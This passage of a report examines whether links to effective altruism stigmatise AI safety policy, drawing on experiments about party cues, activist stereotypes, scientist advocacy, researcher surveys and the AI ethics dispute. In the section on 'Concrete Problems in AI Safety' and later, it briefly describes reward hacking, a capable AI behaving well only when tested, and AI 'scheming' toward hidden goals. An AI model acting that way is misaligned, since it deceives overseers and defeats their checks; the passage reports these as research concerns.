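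Cohen's last experiment suggests that party labels change how people interpret a policy, rather than just saving them the trouble of reading about it. In the experiment, 49 liberals read about a job-training programme and wrote editorials that they believed would reach policymakers. Of those who saw no party label, 76% wrote in favour. Of those who read that Democrats opposed the programme, 71% wrote against it. Both groups remembered about the same number of details, but the second group was more likely to see the programme as offering menial work or low pay. People could similarly interpret a rule that makes companies test their AI models as ordinary product safety or as a favour to the biggest companies, depending on who proposes it.

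The students didn't notice that party views had influenced them. In the first experiment, they rated the details of the proposal as a major influence on their opinion (5.7 out of 7) and the views of the typical Democrat or Republican as a minor one (3.3). Officials who reject a proposal may therefore not know whether its backers affected their decision.

These effects are very large, partly because of how Cohen designed the experiments. The students were committed partisans, the parties were almost unanimous, and nobody had heard of the scheme before. Cohen expected labels to matter much less on subjects such as abortion, where people already know what they think. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes research by Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, in which people relied less on party cues when they had clear information about a policy. Urging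 them to think harder made no measurable difference.

McConnell (2022), in *'The Green New Deal' as partisan cue*, surveyed 1,203 residents of the rural western United States and found strong evidence that the phrase "Green New Deal," which people associate with Democrats, signals a party even though it doesn't name one. "Effective altruist" could become a similar signal for voters who first hear the term from a politician they trust.

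But Cohen's students may simply have moved towards people they liked, which isn't stigma.

### Activists people dislike

In five studies of how people see environmentalists and feminists, Bashir, Lockwood and colleagues (*The Ironic Impact of Activists*, 2013) found that negative stereotypes made participants less willing to associate with the activists or adopt the behaviour they promoted. In a passage quoted in Jezebel's *Nobody Likes Feminists or Environmentalists*, they report that people were less motivated to behave in environmentally friendly ways when the advice came from a "typical" environmentalist than when it came from an "atypical" one or from someone the researchers had left undefined. The comparison with the undefined person shows that the stereotype lowered motivation, and not only that an unusually likeable activist raised it.

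Bashir and colleagues warned that "seemingly zealous dedication to a social cause may backfire", The Psychologist reported. Effective altruists, with their giving pledges and their concern for the far future, fit that description rather well. But the researchers were measuring whether people would change their own habits, which is much more demanding than supporting a law that applies to a few large companies.

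People also judge activists by their methods. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, three of them preregistered, with a total of 3,399 participants according to PsyPost's *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (2020). Participants read about protests and supported the movement less when its methods were more extreme, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. Even people who shared the protesters' politics reacted this way. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Activist's Dilemma* describes conservatives losing sympathy for anti-abortion activists who blocked a clinic entrance, and liberals losing sympathy for protesters who stopped carloads of Trump supporters from reaching a campaign event.

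Extreme protest also weakened support for a movement's "central positions", according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. This is stigma by association, because blocking a road, for example, gives people no evidence about the climate. The effect on opinion is probably smaller for issues whose morality people have debated for decades, such as abortion.

Activists seem not to expect this. In a pilot survey of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme methods, and respondents thought such methods would win the public over. People inside a movement may be poor judges of how their actions affect its agenda.

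In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found that extremists who put people off can still increase support for moderates with the same cause. They had 1,116 Americans read about one animal-rights group and then about a second, moderate group, which was described the same way to everyone. The first group's tactics were either holding marches and teach-ins or dousing meat trucks with blood and entrails, and its goal was either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals.

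In one experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them from 3.9 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale. A radical agenda reduced support about twice as much, from 4.5 to 2.5. But support for a moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 when the other group used radical tactics, because the moderate group's own methods looked reasonable by comparison. In a second experiment, on the climate movement, 1,656 people rated their support for the moderate group at 73 out of 100 when the other group used radical tactics and 69 when it did not. Their willingness to attend one of the moderate group's events or sign its petition rose from 49 to 53. The increase in support was small in both experiments, at about a seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much answers vary from person to person. A radical agenda made no difference to support for the moderate group in either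 experiment.

These results are mildly reassuring for AI safety. A group that marches peacefully for a worldwide halt to AI development has a radical agenda but moderate tactics. The results suggest it might be unpopular itself but should have little effect on support for a group that only wants safety tests.

However, the experiments made the groups easy to tell apart, because participants read about two organisations with different names within a few minutes. Simpson and colleagues warn that opponents could weaken or reverse the benefit by convincing the public that moderates and radicals are one group. Critics do this when they call everyone worried about AI an effective altruist. The climate experiment also showed a hint of guilt by association. After the researchers accounted for participants' impression that other people supported the moderates, the remaining effect of radical tactics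 was negative.

Simpson and colleagues also found no loss of support for climate policy in general, whereas Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that extreme protest reduced support for the cause. The results may differ because everyone in the Simpson study also read about a moderate group, and so could support the cause without siding with people who threw stones.

### Scientists who take sides

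Many of the people warning about AI are researchers, and researchers often fear that campaigning will damage their credibility. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested this in the summer of 2014, as one of the team explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. They asked over 1,200 American adults to read a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him. The versions ranged from a plain statement that carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million to calls for specific action, such as limiting emissions from coal power plants.

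The credibility of Wilson and of scientists in general hardly changed between versions of the Facebook post, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. The exception was a call for more nuclear power plants, which slightly lowered Wilson's credibility. The researchers concluded that people may care more about what a scientist advocates than about whether the scientist advocates at all. But a single Facebook post is a mild form of advocacy, and the team did not test rallies, opinion articles or civil disobedience. In *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned colleagues not to take them as permission to say anything they liked.

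Backing a politician is much riskier. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment with 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half saw a summary of the endorsement, and the other half saw an announcement of the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose. The endorsement also did not change views of which candidate would have handled the pandemic better.

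Behaviour changed as well. While the Delta variant was spreading, Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had read about the new design asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 23% of those who had read about the endorsement.

Some of this loss of trust was reasonable, because endorsing a candidate is evidence about a journal's impartiality. It is weaker evidence about how much the journal knows, yet trust in its knowledge fell more than trust in its impartiality. A Trump supporter might reply that *Nature* had misjudged Trump and could be misjudging other things. That inference isn't absurd, but judging a candidate's record is very different from judging a vaccine's effectiveness.

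The fall in trust was two to three times as large among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure the journal had made one. This suggests that an embarrassing association does the most harm when people first learn of it. Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general fell by only about 0.15 standard deviations, and their belief in human-caused climate change did not measurably fall, even though Zhang showed them a statement about the scientific consensus under *Nature*'s name. People had already made up their minds about the climate, but fewer have done so about AI, so losing trust in the messenger could matter more there.

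Together with Kotcher's result, this suggests that an AI researcher can call for a law without losing much credibility, but should be much more careful about becoming identified with a political side.

### Party cues in climate opinion

Most of these experiments measured a reaction within minutes, and it might fade within days. Climate opinion polls let researchers look for similar effects over decades. An *elite cue* is a signal from a party leader or other prominent figure that people use to decide what to think of an issue. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) asked whether such cues explain why Republicans have become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. They combined nearly 200 polls into a measure of scepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986, and used software to track news coverage. Scepticism was associated with cues from party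 elites, especially Democrats. They conclude that Republicans turned against the science partly because prominent Democrats were promoting it, which would be a case of stigma by association on a national scale.

Their data can show that scepticism and Democratic messages rose and fell together, but not that one caused the other. Democrats presumably talked most about the climate when they were trying to pass laws, which is also when fossil-fuel companies and Republican politicians had most reason to fight back. Merkley and Stecula therefore added an experiment on 3,000 Americans to test whether party cues can change opinions. Even a clear result would not show how much of the change since the 1980s came from cues.

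They also argue that there is little evidence that industry misinformation reached the public directly. In Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, George Marshall, who founded the charity Climate Outreach, objects that oil companies and libertarian think tanks prepared the ground with their arguments. On that view, Democratic politicians only set off a reaction that these groups had made possible. Marshall adds that a confident professional with a good story will beat a nervous scientist full of caveats.

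Meyer (2018), in *Political Parties and Climate Change Skepticism*, isolates the cause better by comparing states where a Republican narrowly won the governorship with states where a Democrat did. Luck largely decides extremely close elections, so the two groups of states should otherwise be similar. Meyer found that electing a Republican governor made Republican residents about 11 to 16 percentage points less likely to believe in global warming but had no such effect on Democrats.

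This is good evidence that party leaders influence opinion, but it doesn't fit easily with a backlash against Democrats. If Democratic messengers put Republicans off, Republicans with a Democratic governor should have been more sceptical, but they were less so. A governor is not a national figure, and both effects may be real. Which effect is larger matters for AI safety. If voters mostly react against the other party, the main danger is that its politicians adopt the cause, but if they mostly follow their own leaders, Republican voters' views will depend on what Republican leaders say about AI, regardless of who raised the alarm first.

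A different messenger can also make a message more persuasive. In *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland showed 1,850 people an appeal about climate change attributed to Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, military officials or climate scientists. The appeal could have more impact when it was attributed to the military or to Republicans. Surprise may be part of the reason. In Cohen's first experiment, Republican backing helped the generous welfare scheme (4.9) more than the harsh one (3.7), even though people would expect Republicans to support the harsh one. Readers may have assumed that politicians who went against their usual views had a good reason.

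### Who recognises the label?

A label can only put off people who know what it means. The following invented example shows why that matters.

Suppose 60% of voters and 60% of congressional staff favour a law on AI testing. An opponent then points out that effective altruists drafted it. Support drops by 20 percentage points among people who recognise the label and stays the same among everyone else. To get the overall drop, multiply the share of people who recognise the label by the drop among them:

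- If 20% of voters recognise it, support falls by 0.2 × 20 = 4 points, and 56% of voters still favour the law.
- If 90% of staff recognise it, support falls by 0.9 × 20 = 18 points, and only 42% of staff still favour it.

People who know the label react equally badly in both groups, but the law loses its majority only among the staff.

Only 1–2% of voters actually recognized the effective altruism label in early 2025, so the same reaction would then have lowered support for the law by at most 0.4 points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. We can therefore learn almost nothing from a poll that finds the public unmoved about whether the label is doing harm in Washington. Recognition can also rise quickly, because officials who denounce effective altruism on television teach viewers both the label and what to think of it.

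The weakest assumption in the example is that staff and voters who know the label react equally strongly. Staff have more information about the law itself, which should make them rely less on labels, and some have worked with effective altruists and formed their own opinions. But Cohen's better-informed students were just as easy to sway. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that exposure to news was perhaps the strongest predictor of climate scepticism among conservatives but had no influence on their views about evolution. People who follow politics closely know more, but they also hear more of what their leaders want them to think, and congressional staff follow politics more closely than almost anybody.

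### Legislators are not volunteers

The people in these experiments risked almost nothing by answering, whereas a legislator can lose a primary election over a vote. A legislator might therefore have no objection to effective altruists and still avoid their bill, because a rival could mention the connection in an advertisement. An experiment that measured only private opinions would miss this and underestimate how much the label hurts the bill. Political pressure can also favor the bill, if voters in the district are frightened of AI or a major donor wants it passed.

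Most participants also saw a label only once and answered a few minutes later, with nobody arguing the other side, whereas a bill usually takes months. In that time, its sponsors can explain it, amend it and find better-known supporters, and McKay's finding suggests that clear information about what the bill does would weaken the label's effect. But opponents can use the same months to repeat the label until every office knows it.

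Cohen's students persuaded themselves that their party was right, but a member of Congress may also vote with party leaders without being persuaded, because leaders influence committee seats and campaign money. Legislators also give voters many of the cues that these experiments test. When the parties have not yet settled their positions on a subject, a few prominent members can decide what everyone else later sees as the party's view.

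Finally, experimenters report averages, but a legislature doesn't act on its average opinion. An 18-point fall among staff would change nothing if the few people writing the bill didn't share the dislike, and one hostile committee chair could stop a bill that most members wanted.

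## How have AI researchers treated the concern?

Legislators and their staff cannot easily judge whether people might lose control of advanced AI, so they tend to ask AI researchers. For many years, most of those researchers thought the idea was science fiction. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, brought together a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term effects of their work. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the safety of genetic engineering in 1975.

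*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the interim report by the panel's chairs, described "overall skepticism" about the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The panel was equally sceptical of an *intelligence explosion*, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. The chairs associated such ideas with futurists, science-fiction writers and the general public. The panel wanted researchers to explain to outsiders how unlikely the radical outcomes were, and to turn attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges" such as privacy.

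This was a milder form of boundary work than the chemists' treatment of Drexler. The panel called loss of control unlikely, not impossible, and its members had a technical reason for doubt, since many AI scientists found their field's progress disappointingly slow. They also wanted more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion to help estimate its likelihood.

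About five years later, Selman recalled in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the warnings had come "from outside AI" and had seemed too alarmist. By then a good fraction of researchers had changed their minds, mainly, in Selman's view, because machines were finally starting to see and hear after more than 50 years of work. So the source of the warnings had counted against them in 2009, but researchers changed their minds mostly because of evidence of progress in AI.

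### From superintelligence to cleaning robots

Researchers could now express concern in public if they chose their words carefully. Belfield (2020) reports in *Activism by the AI Community* that a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 led to an open letter, signed by over 8,000 people, calling for safe and beneficial AI. The letter came with a research agenda and did not mention extinction.

Many researchers still disliked discussing AI's long-term dangers. Conn watched four White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016 and described them in *Transcript* (2016), an interview for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. Speakers repeatedly insisted that nobody needed to discuss long-term dangers yet, then described their own work on control, transparency and bias. Andrew Ng, a prominent researcher at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared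 worrying about such dangers to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Conn then handed over to Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, who interviewed Dario Amodei. Amodei had just published a paper that made the worry much easier for these researchers to accept. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, meaning harm from a system whose designers had intended something else. They illustrated five research problems with an imaginary cleaning robot:

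- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase while moving a box, because its goal mentions only the box.
- Reward hacking: it earns points for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- Scalable oversight: it cannot ask its owner about every object, so it has to learn from a few answers what to throw away.
- Safe exploration: it tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
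- Distributional shift: it learns to clean offices and then behaves dangerously in a factory.

The first two problems are small versions of Nick Bostrom's argument about superintelligence, in which a machine pursues exactly the goal its designers specified and ruins everything they left out. Amodei and colleagues cited that argument but wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively. Olah's (2016) post for Google, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most previous discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". Amodei told Baum that Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky came "from outside the ML field" (machine learning). He called their work thought-provoking but said researchers should for now stick to systems like those that already existed.

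"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" brought one of the futurists' main ideas into ordinary research without aligning itself with them. Amodei and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote it, had ties to the movement, and by 2017 both were advising Open Philanthropy. But they were also accomplished machine-learning researchers, and others in the field could run experiments on the paper's five problems without having an opinion about superintelligence.

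Nanotechnology researchers had replaced grey goo with a different danger, the toxicity of nanoparticles, and progress on one did not help with the other. By contrast, a cleaning robot and a superintelligence might cheat for the same reason. It is still disputed whether engineers can learn from the robot how to stop a superintelligence from cheating, since a much more capable system could recognise tests and behave well during them for that reason.

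Some critics thought the reframing still left out too much. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe matched three of the five problems to failures of real systems. They found that the vocabulary described part of what had gone wrong, but that understanding the failures also required looking at the organisations and people around the systems.

### The extinction statement

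On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. They had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for the work on neural networks that underlies modern AI, and they were far more eminent than anyone in effective altruism. Hinton had left Google that month to speak freely. After they signed, critics could no longer say that the warning came only from outside the field. The field was still divided, however, and LeCun did not sign and continued to dismiss the danger.

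Critics also noticed who else had signed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build advanced AI, lists five of the statement's best-known supporters, three of whom ran leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei, by then at Anthropic. Their support made the warning harder to ignore but also encouraged suspicion that the companies were advertising how powerful their products were.

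One way to test for stigma is to see how people receive an old claim when respected outsiders make it on the same evidence. Hinton and Bengio seem to fit this test, except that the evidence had changed. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months earlier and the much stronger GPT-4 in March, and Hinton said that recent systems had changed his mind.

Surveys give a better clue to what researchers believed. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, led surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Each time, the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction was 5%. In the same summer that Conn heard speakers insist that long-term risks were not worth discussing, half of the researchers who answered Grace's question gave such an outcome at least a 5% chance. If those answers are representative, researchers' beliefs changed less in 2023 than their willingness to voice them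 in public, which would suggest that fear of looking foolish had kept many of them quiet. But someone could also accept a 5% risk in the distant future and sincerely think it too early to work on it, and people may choose 5% when they have no idea.

### What researchers believe now

The 2023 survey drew answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences or in leading journals. One version of its extinction question also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and 1,321 people answered it. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority who gave very high estimates raised the mean. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as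 bad as extinction. Respondents broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers might have leaned towards an alarmist view. AI Impacts began as a project of Yudkowsky's institute, so critics had a reason to check its methods. In a reply, AI Impacts' *FAQ* explained that everyone who completed the survey had answered two questions about extinction or something similar, and that of four versions of the questions, three produced a median of 5% and one produced 10%. This addresses the concern about wording, but only about 15% of those invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more willing to do so.

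AI researchers are much less pessimistic than the people most involved in the cause. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Someone who discounts that figure because it comes from the movement can use the lower one from researchers at large, though even a 5% chance of human extinction would be intolerable in any other industry.

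Few AI researchers mention extinction when asked what worries them most about AI. University College London put that question to over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 3.4% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk and another 4.0% mentioned alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common concern, at 10.6%. Karanam saw this as a correction to media hype. But the result is compatible with Grace's, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may well worry more about something likelier. Algorithmic bias, a central concern of many critics of AI safety, came up in only 4.5% of answers.

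Experts asked in late 2025 to rate many risks at once were more alarmed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts gave their judgements over three rounds. If AI development continued as usual, they gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack could be catastrophic without threatening humanity's survival.

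In September 2026 leading researchers backed an Anthropic researcher's warning about human extinction. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". By November the unease had spread well beyond safety campaigners. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) described a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Researchers in Grace's survey three years earlier had disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain.

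### A field with its own institutions

As the concern became respectable, social scientists began to study the people who had kept it alive. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, treated them as a community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge, and examined how its members recruit, argue and publish. They looked at four practices:

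- Web forums and career advice bring in students and direct them towards jobs.
- Forecasts put dates and probabilities on future AI systems.
- Research papers turn the community's moral concerns into technical problems.
- Prize competitions pay newcomers to work on those problems.

Ahmed and colleagues describe a hypothetical student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job at an AI company and only later realises that one community influenced every step. People who followed this path now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so the community's ideas reach officials through all three. An official who hears the same advice from a company, a professor and a think tank may believe that three independent sources agree.

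The worry is that such a community mixes its moral convictions with its claims to knowledge, and that outsiders need to understand this before they can evaluate the claims. The same worry applies to other communities, including the editors of the special issue of the journal *First Monday* in which Ahmed and colleagues' paper appeared. Those editors had convictions too, and argued that the power and wealth of a few industrialists constrain what computer scientists can publish, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Ahmed and colleagues did not compare the AI safety community with its rivals in any depth, so their study shows how that community works but not whether it is more closed than others.

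Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives more specific examples. Transformer is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate them. Many safety researchers post their work on LessWrong instead of submitting it to journals. To join the related Alignment Forum, a researcher has to win the trust of existing members, and professional work on the subject is not enough. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, collected the reasons people gave for not publishing in ordinary venues. One was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Researchers in neighbouring fields complain that newcomers rediscover existing methods.

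The main defence of these habits is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Academics also helped create the separation. Krueger says that until recently most of them considered the subject "very fringe", and Naomi Saphra of Harvard compares their attitude to suspicion of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". People whom universities avoided built their own institutions, which academics can now criticise for being closed. Many students no longer share the suspicion. Applications to one training programme for safety researchers rose about twentyfold in three years.

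Researchers who take the danger seriously have also raised the problem. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers, eager for success, read too much into anecdotes. Summerfield and colleagues warned that a small, close group of authors who expect dangerous AI could make the same mistake. Their criticism is a reason to check the work, and it would be equally fair if everyone liked the authors.

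#### The dispute at NIST

In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government agency that develops technical standards for American industry, were in revolt over Christiano's expected appointment to a senior post at its new US AI Safety Institute. According to VentureBeat's anonymous sources, some staff and scientists had threatened to resign because they feared that his links to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity.

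The following month Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, confirmed Christiano's appointment as the institute's head of AI safety. The revolt is harder to confirm, because no member of staff publicly put their name to the threats and no wave of resignations followed.

Christiano was well qualified, having led safety research at OpenAI and helped invent the method of training on human feedback that made ChatGPT useful. Some concern about independence was still reasonable, because Christiano had spoken in 2023 of perhaps a fifty-fifty chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level and, according to Transformer, is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. An agency can manage a conflict of interest by keeping an official out of particular decisions. Objecting to an official's philosophy is closer to stigma by association, because an evaluator can believe in longtermism and still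 measure a model correctly. The objection did not prevent the appointment, and Christiano was still head of safety after the Trump administration had renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### The quarrel with AI ethics

The most persistent scientific criticism of AI safety comes from researchers in AI ethics, who also want to restrain AI companies but study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the mistreatment of workers. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and more than 30,000 people signed it. Some ethics researchers attacked the letter for emphasising speculative dangers over harms the industry was already causing.

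Ethics researchers had strong evidence that existing AI systems cause harm. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Other researchers could repeat that measurement, and companies could fix the fault. Nobody has a comparable measurement of the chance of extinction. Ethics researchers fear that dramatic stories about the future will use up the limited attention of regulators and funders. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) reviewed the assumptions behind claims of existential risk and argued for studying how institutions use AI instead of starting from the worst imaginable outcome.

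Gebru (2022) also argued, in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, that the movement was driving research in the name of safety while creating a race to build harmful systems. This has some historical support, since people worried about AI helped found both OpenAI and Anthropic, which now compete to build the most capable models. Someone can accept all of the safety researchers' claims about the danger and still conclude that the researchers made it worse.

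Safety researchers reply that society cannot wait for measured cases of a harm that nobody would survive. They also point out that no known method guarantees that a very capable AI will share human goals, and that their critics have often insulted them instead of making an argument. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, collected some of these insults, including the dismissal of language models as "spicy autocorrect". That dismissal has become harder to defend as the models have improved. An ethics researcher who now rejects the danger of losing control of AI needs a reason that doesn't depend on the systems being weak.

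Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel to one factual disagreement, about how likely AI is to escape human control. The two groups also differ in values. Safety researchers tend to count everyone equally, including future people, while ethics researchers give priority to people who are already badly off. But both groups want regulation, distrust the companies' promises, blame competition for careless work, and support many of the same policies.

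#### The TESCREAL critique

In 2023 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements supply the motive for building artificial general intelligence. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's institute, DAIR, traces the ideas behind them to Anglo-American eugenics. Their argument, at its strongest, is that people who promise utopia from AI and people who warn of extinction both imagine a future in which superintelligence decides everything, which makes the technology seem inevitable and obscures the option of not building it.

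Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether the label explains anything. The label covers both Yudkowsky, who wants an indefinite halt to AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed it up. An official can therefore infer little from the label about what either will recommend. Other critics of the label, whom Bristow and colleagues cite, say that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe.

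The history of these movements can help identify whose interests their members might overlook. It cannot settle whether engineers will be able to control a machine, and people who use it that way are discounting a claim because of where it came from. The label has nevertheless remained in use. In October 2026, *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026), an opinion article in a London student newspaper, used it to explain the politics of AI safety.

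#### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the claim that talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from present harms in three preregistered experiments published in 2025. They showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines about AI's catastrophic dangers, its present harms, or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the bigger concern.

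This is good evidence against the claim that ordinary readers can worry about only one thing. It doesn't settle the complaint about institutions, because their money and time are limited. A funder can't spend the same million dollars on two things, and a legislative committee has only so many days for hearings.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely work together. Among more than 6,000 papers from major AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, over 80% of collaborations were within one field or the other, and about 5% of the papers accounted for most of the links between the two. Dislike may be part of the reason, but so is training, because an expert on discrimination law and an expert on neural networks would seldom write together anyway. The separation still matters for uptake, because if few ethics researchers have worked with anyone in AI safety, most will know the field mainly through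 its reputation.

### Making findings easier to trust

Having other people evaluate the evidence can reduce the effect of a movement's reputation, because a minister who distrusts effective altruists can then cite that evaluation instead of their work. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, governments commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. Bengio led 96 experts in writing the first full edition, published in early 2025, and 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) calls the report the best available synthesis of evidence for AI policy.

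The report's independence has limits. Bengio is one of the best-known people warning about AI, and the writers have to rely on existing research, much of which comes from the safety community. They judge sources by originality, influence and how openly the researchers describe their methods and limitations, and do not require peer review. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cites Grace's survey and RAND's work on extinction, but also a critical study of how people talk existential risk "into being".

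Bommasani points out that gathering evidence is different from forming a consensus, and that no organisation does the latter for AI. Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, try it, using the United Nations' climate panel as a model. Members of that panel argue until they agree or can describe exactly where they differ, state their uncertainty in standard terms and publish dissenting comments. NeurIPS has the prestige for this, but it depends heavily on money from AI companies, so people would doubt a consensus reached there because of its ties to industry rather than to a controversial movement.

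*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes changing how researchers produce evidence. It sets out eight principles, including independent verification, and a graded system of disclosure for results too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish in full. In a pilot check of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. The sample was very small, Navaie alone assessed the papers, and the pilot did not check whether other AI papers do better.

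Independent verification would help more than any change of name, because a sceptic who distrusts the original researchers could rely on somebody else's result. The verifiers would need funding and access to the companies' models. If the funding came from the same few donors who support most AI safety research, critics could reasonably question how independent the verification was.

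## How have funders treated the concern?

AI safety research and independent checks on it both need funding. A wary funder can reject applicants, but applicants who expect rejection may change their proposals first or never submit them. The best general evidence of this comes from public health, where Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, studied scientists whose grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had come under political attack.

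In July 2003 Representative Patrick Toomey tried to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour, and lost by two votes. That October a congressional aide sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 scientists. Republicans said the aide had sent it by mistake. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed every grant on it, defended them all and took no money back.

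Two to three years later, Kempner interviewed 30 of these scientists and sent a survey to all 162 whom the critics had named. Of the 82 who replied, 51% said they now kept "red flag" words such as "gay" and "needle-exchange" out of their grant applications, often on the advice of NIH staff. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Another 24% said they had changed the research as well as the wording, with 17% dropping studies and 7% redesigning them to seem less provocative. Four people had changed jobs, left the country or given up academic research. About a tenth were proud to be on the list.

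People's memories of why they dropped a project are unreliable, and Kempner says the study cannot prove that the controversy was the cause. The people who replied may also have been unusually angry, though three scientists refused to take part because they feared their answers would be subpoenaed. Even if none of the 80 who didn't reply had changed anything, about 26% of the whole group would have changed their wording and 9% would have dropped a study, after a controversy in which no one had lost a grant.

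These scientists were in trouble for their subject, whereas AI safety researchers may also be in trouble for who pays them. Kempner's results still suggest that a funder's decisions can look unaffected while applicants quietly adapt. This is hard to detect because Kempner could not search the NIH's public database to find out whether funding for sex research had fallen, since scientists had removed the telltale words.

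### Who pays for AI safety

#### Donors from the movement

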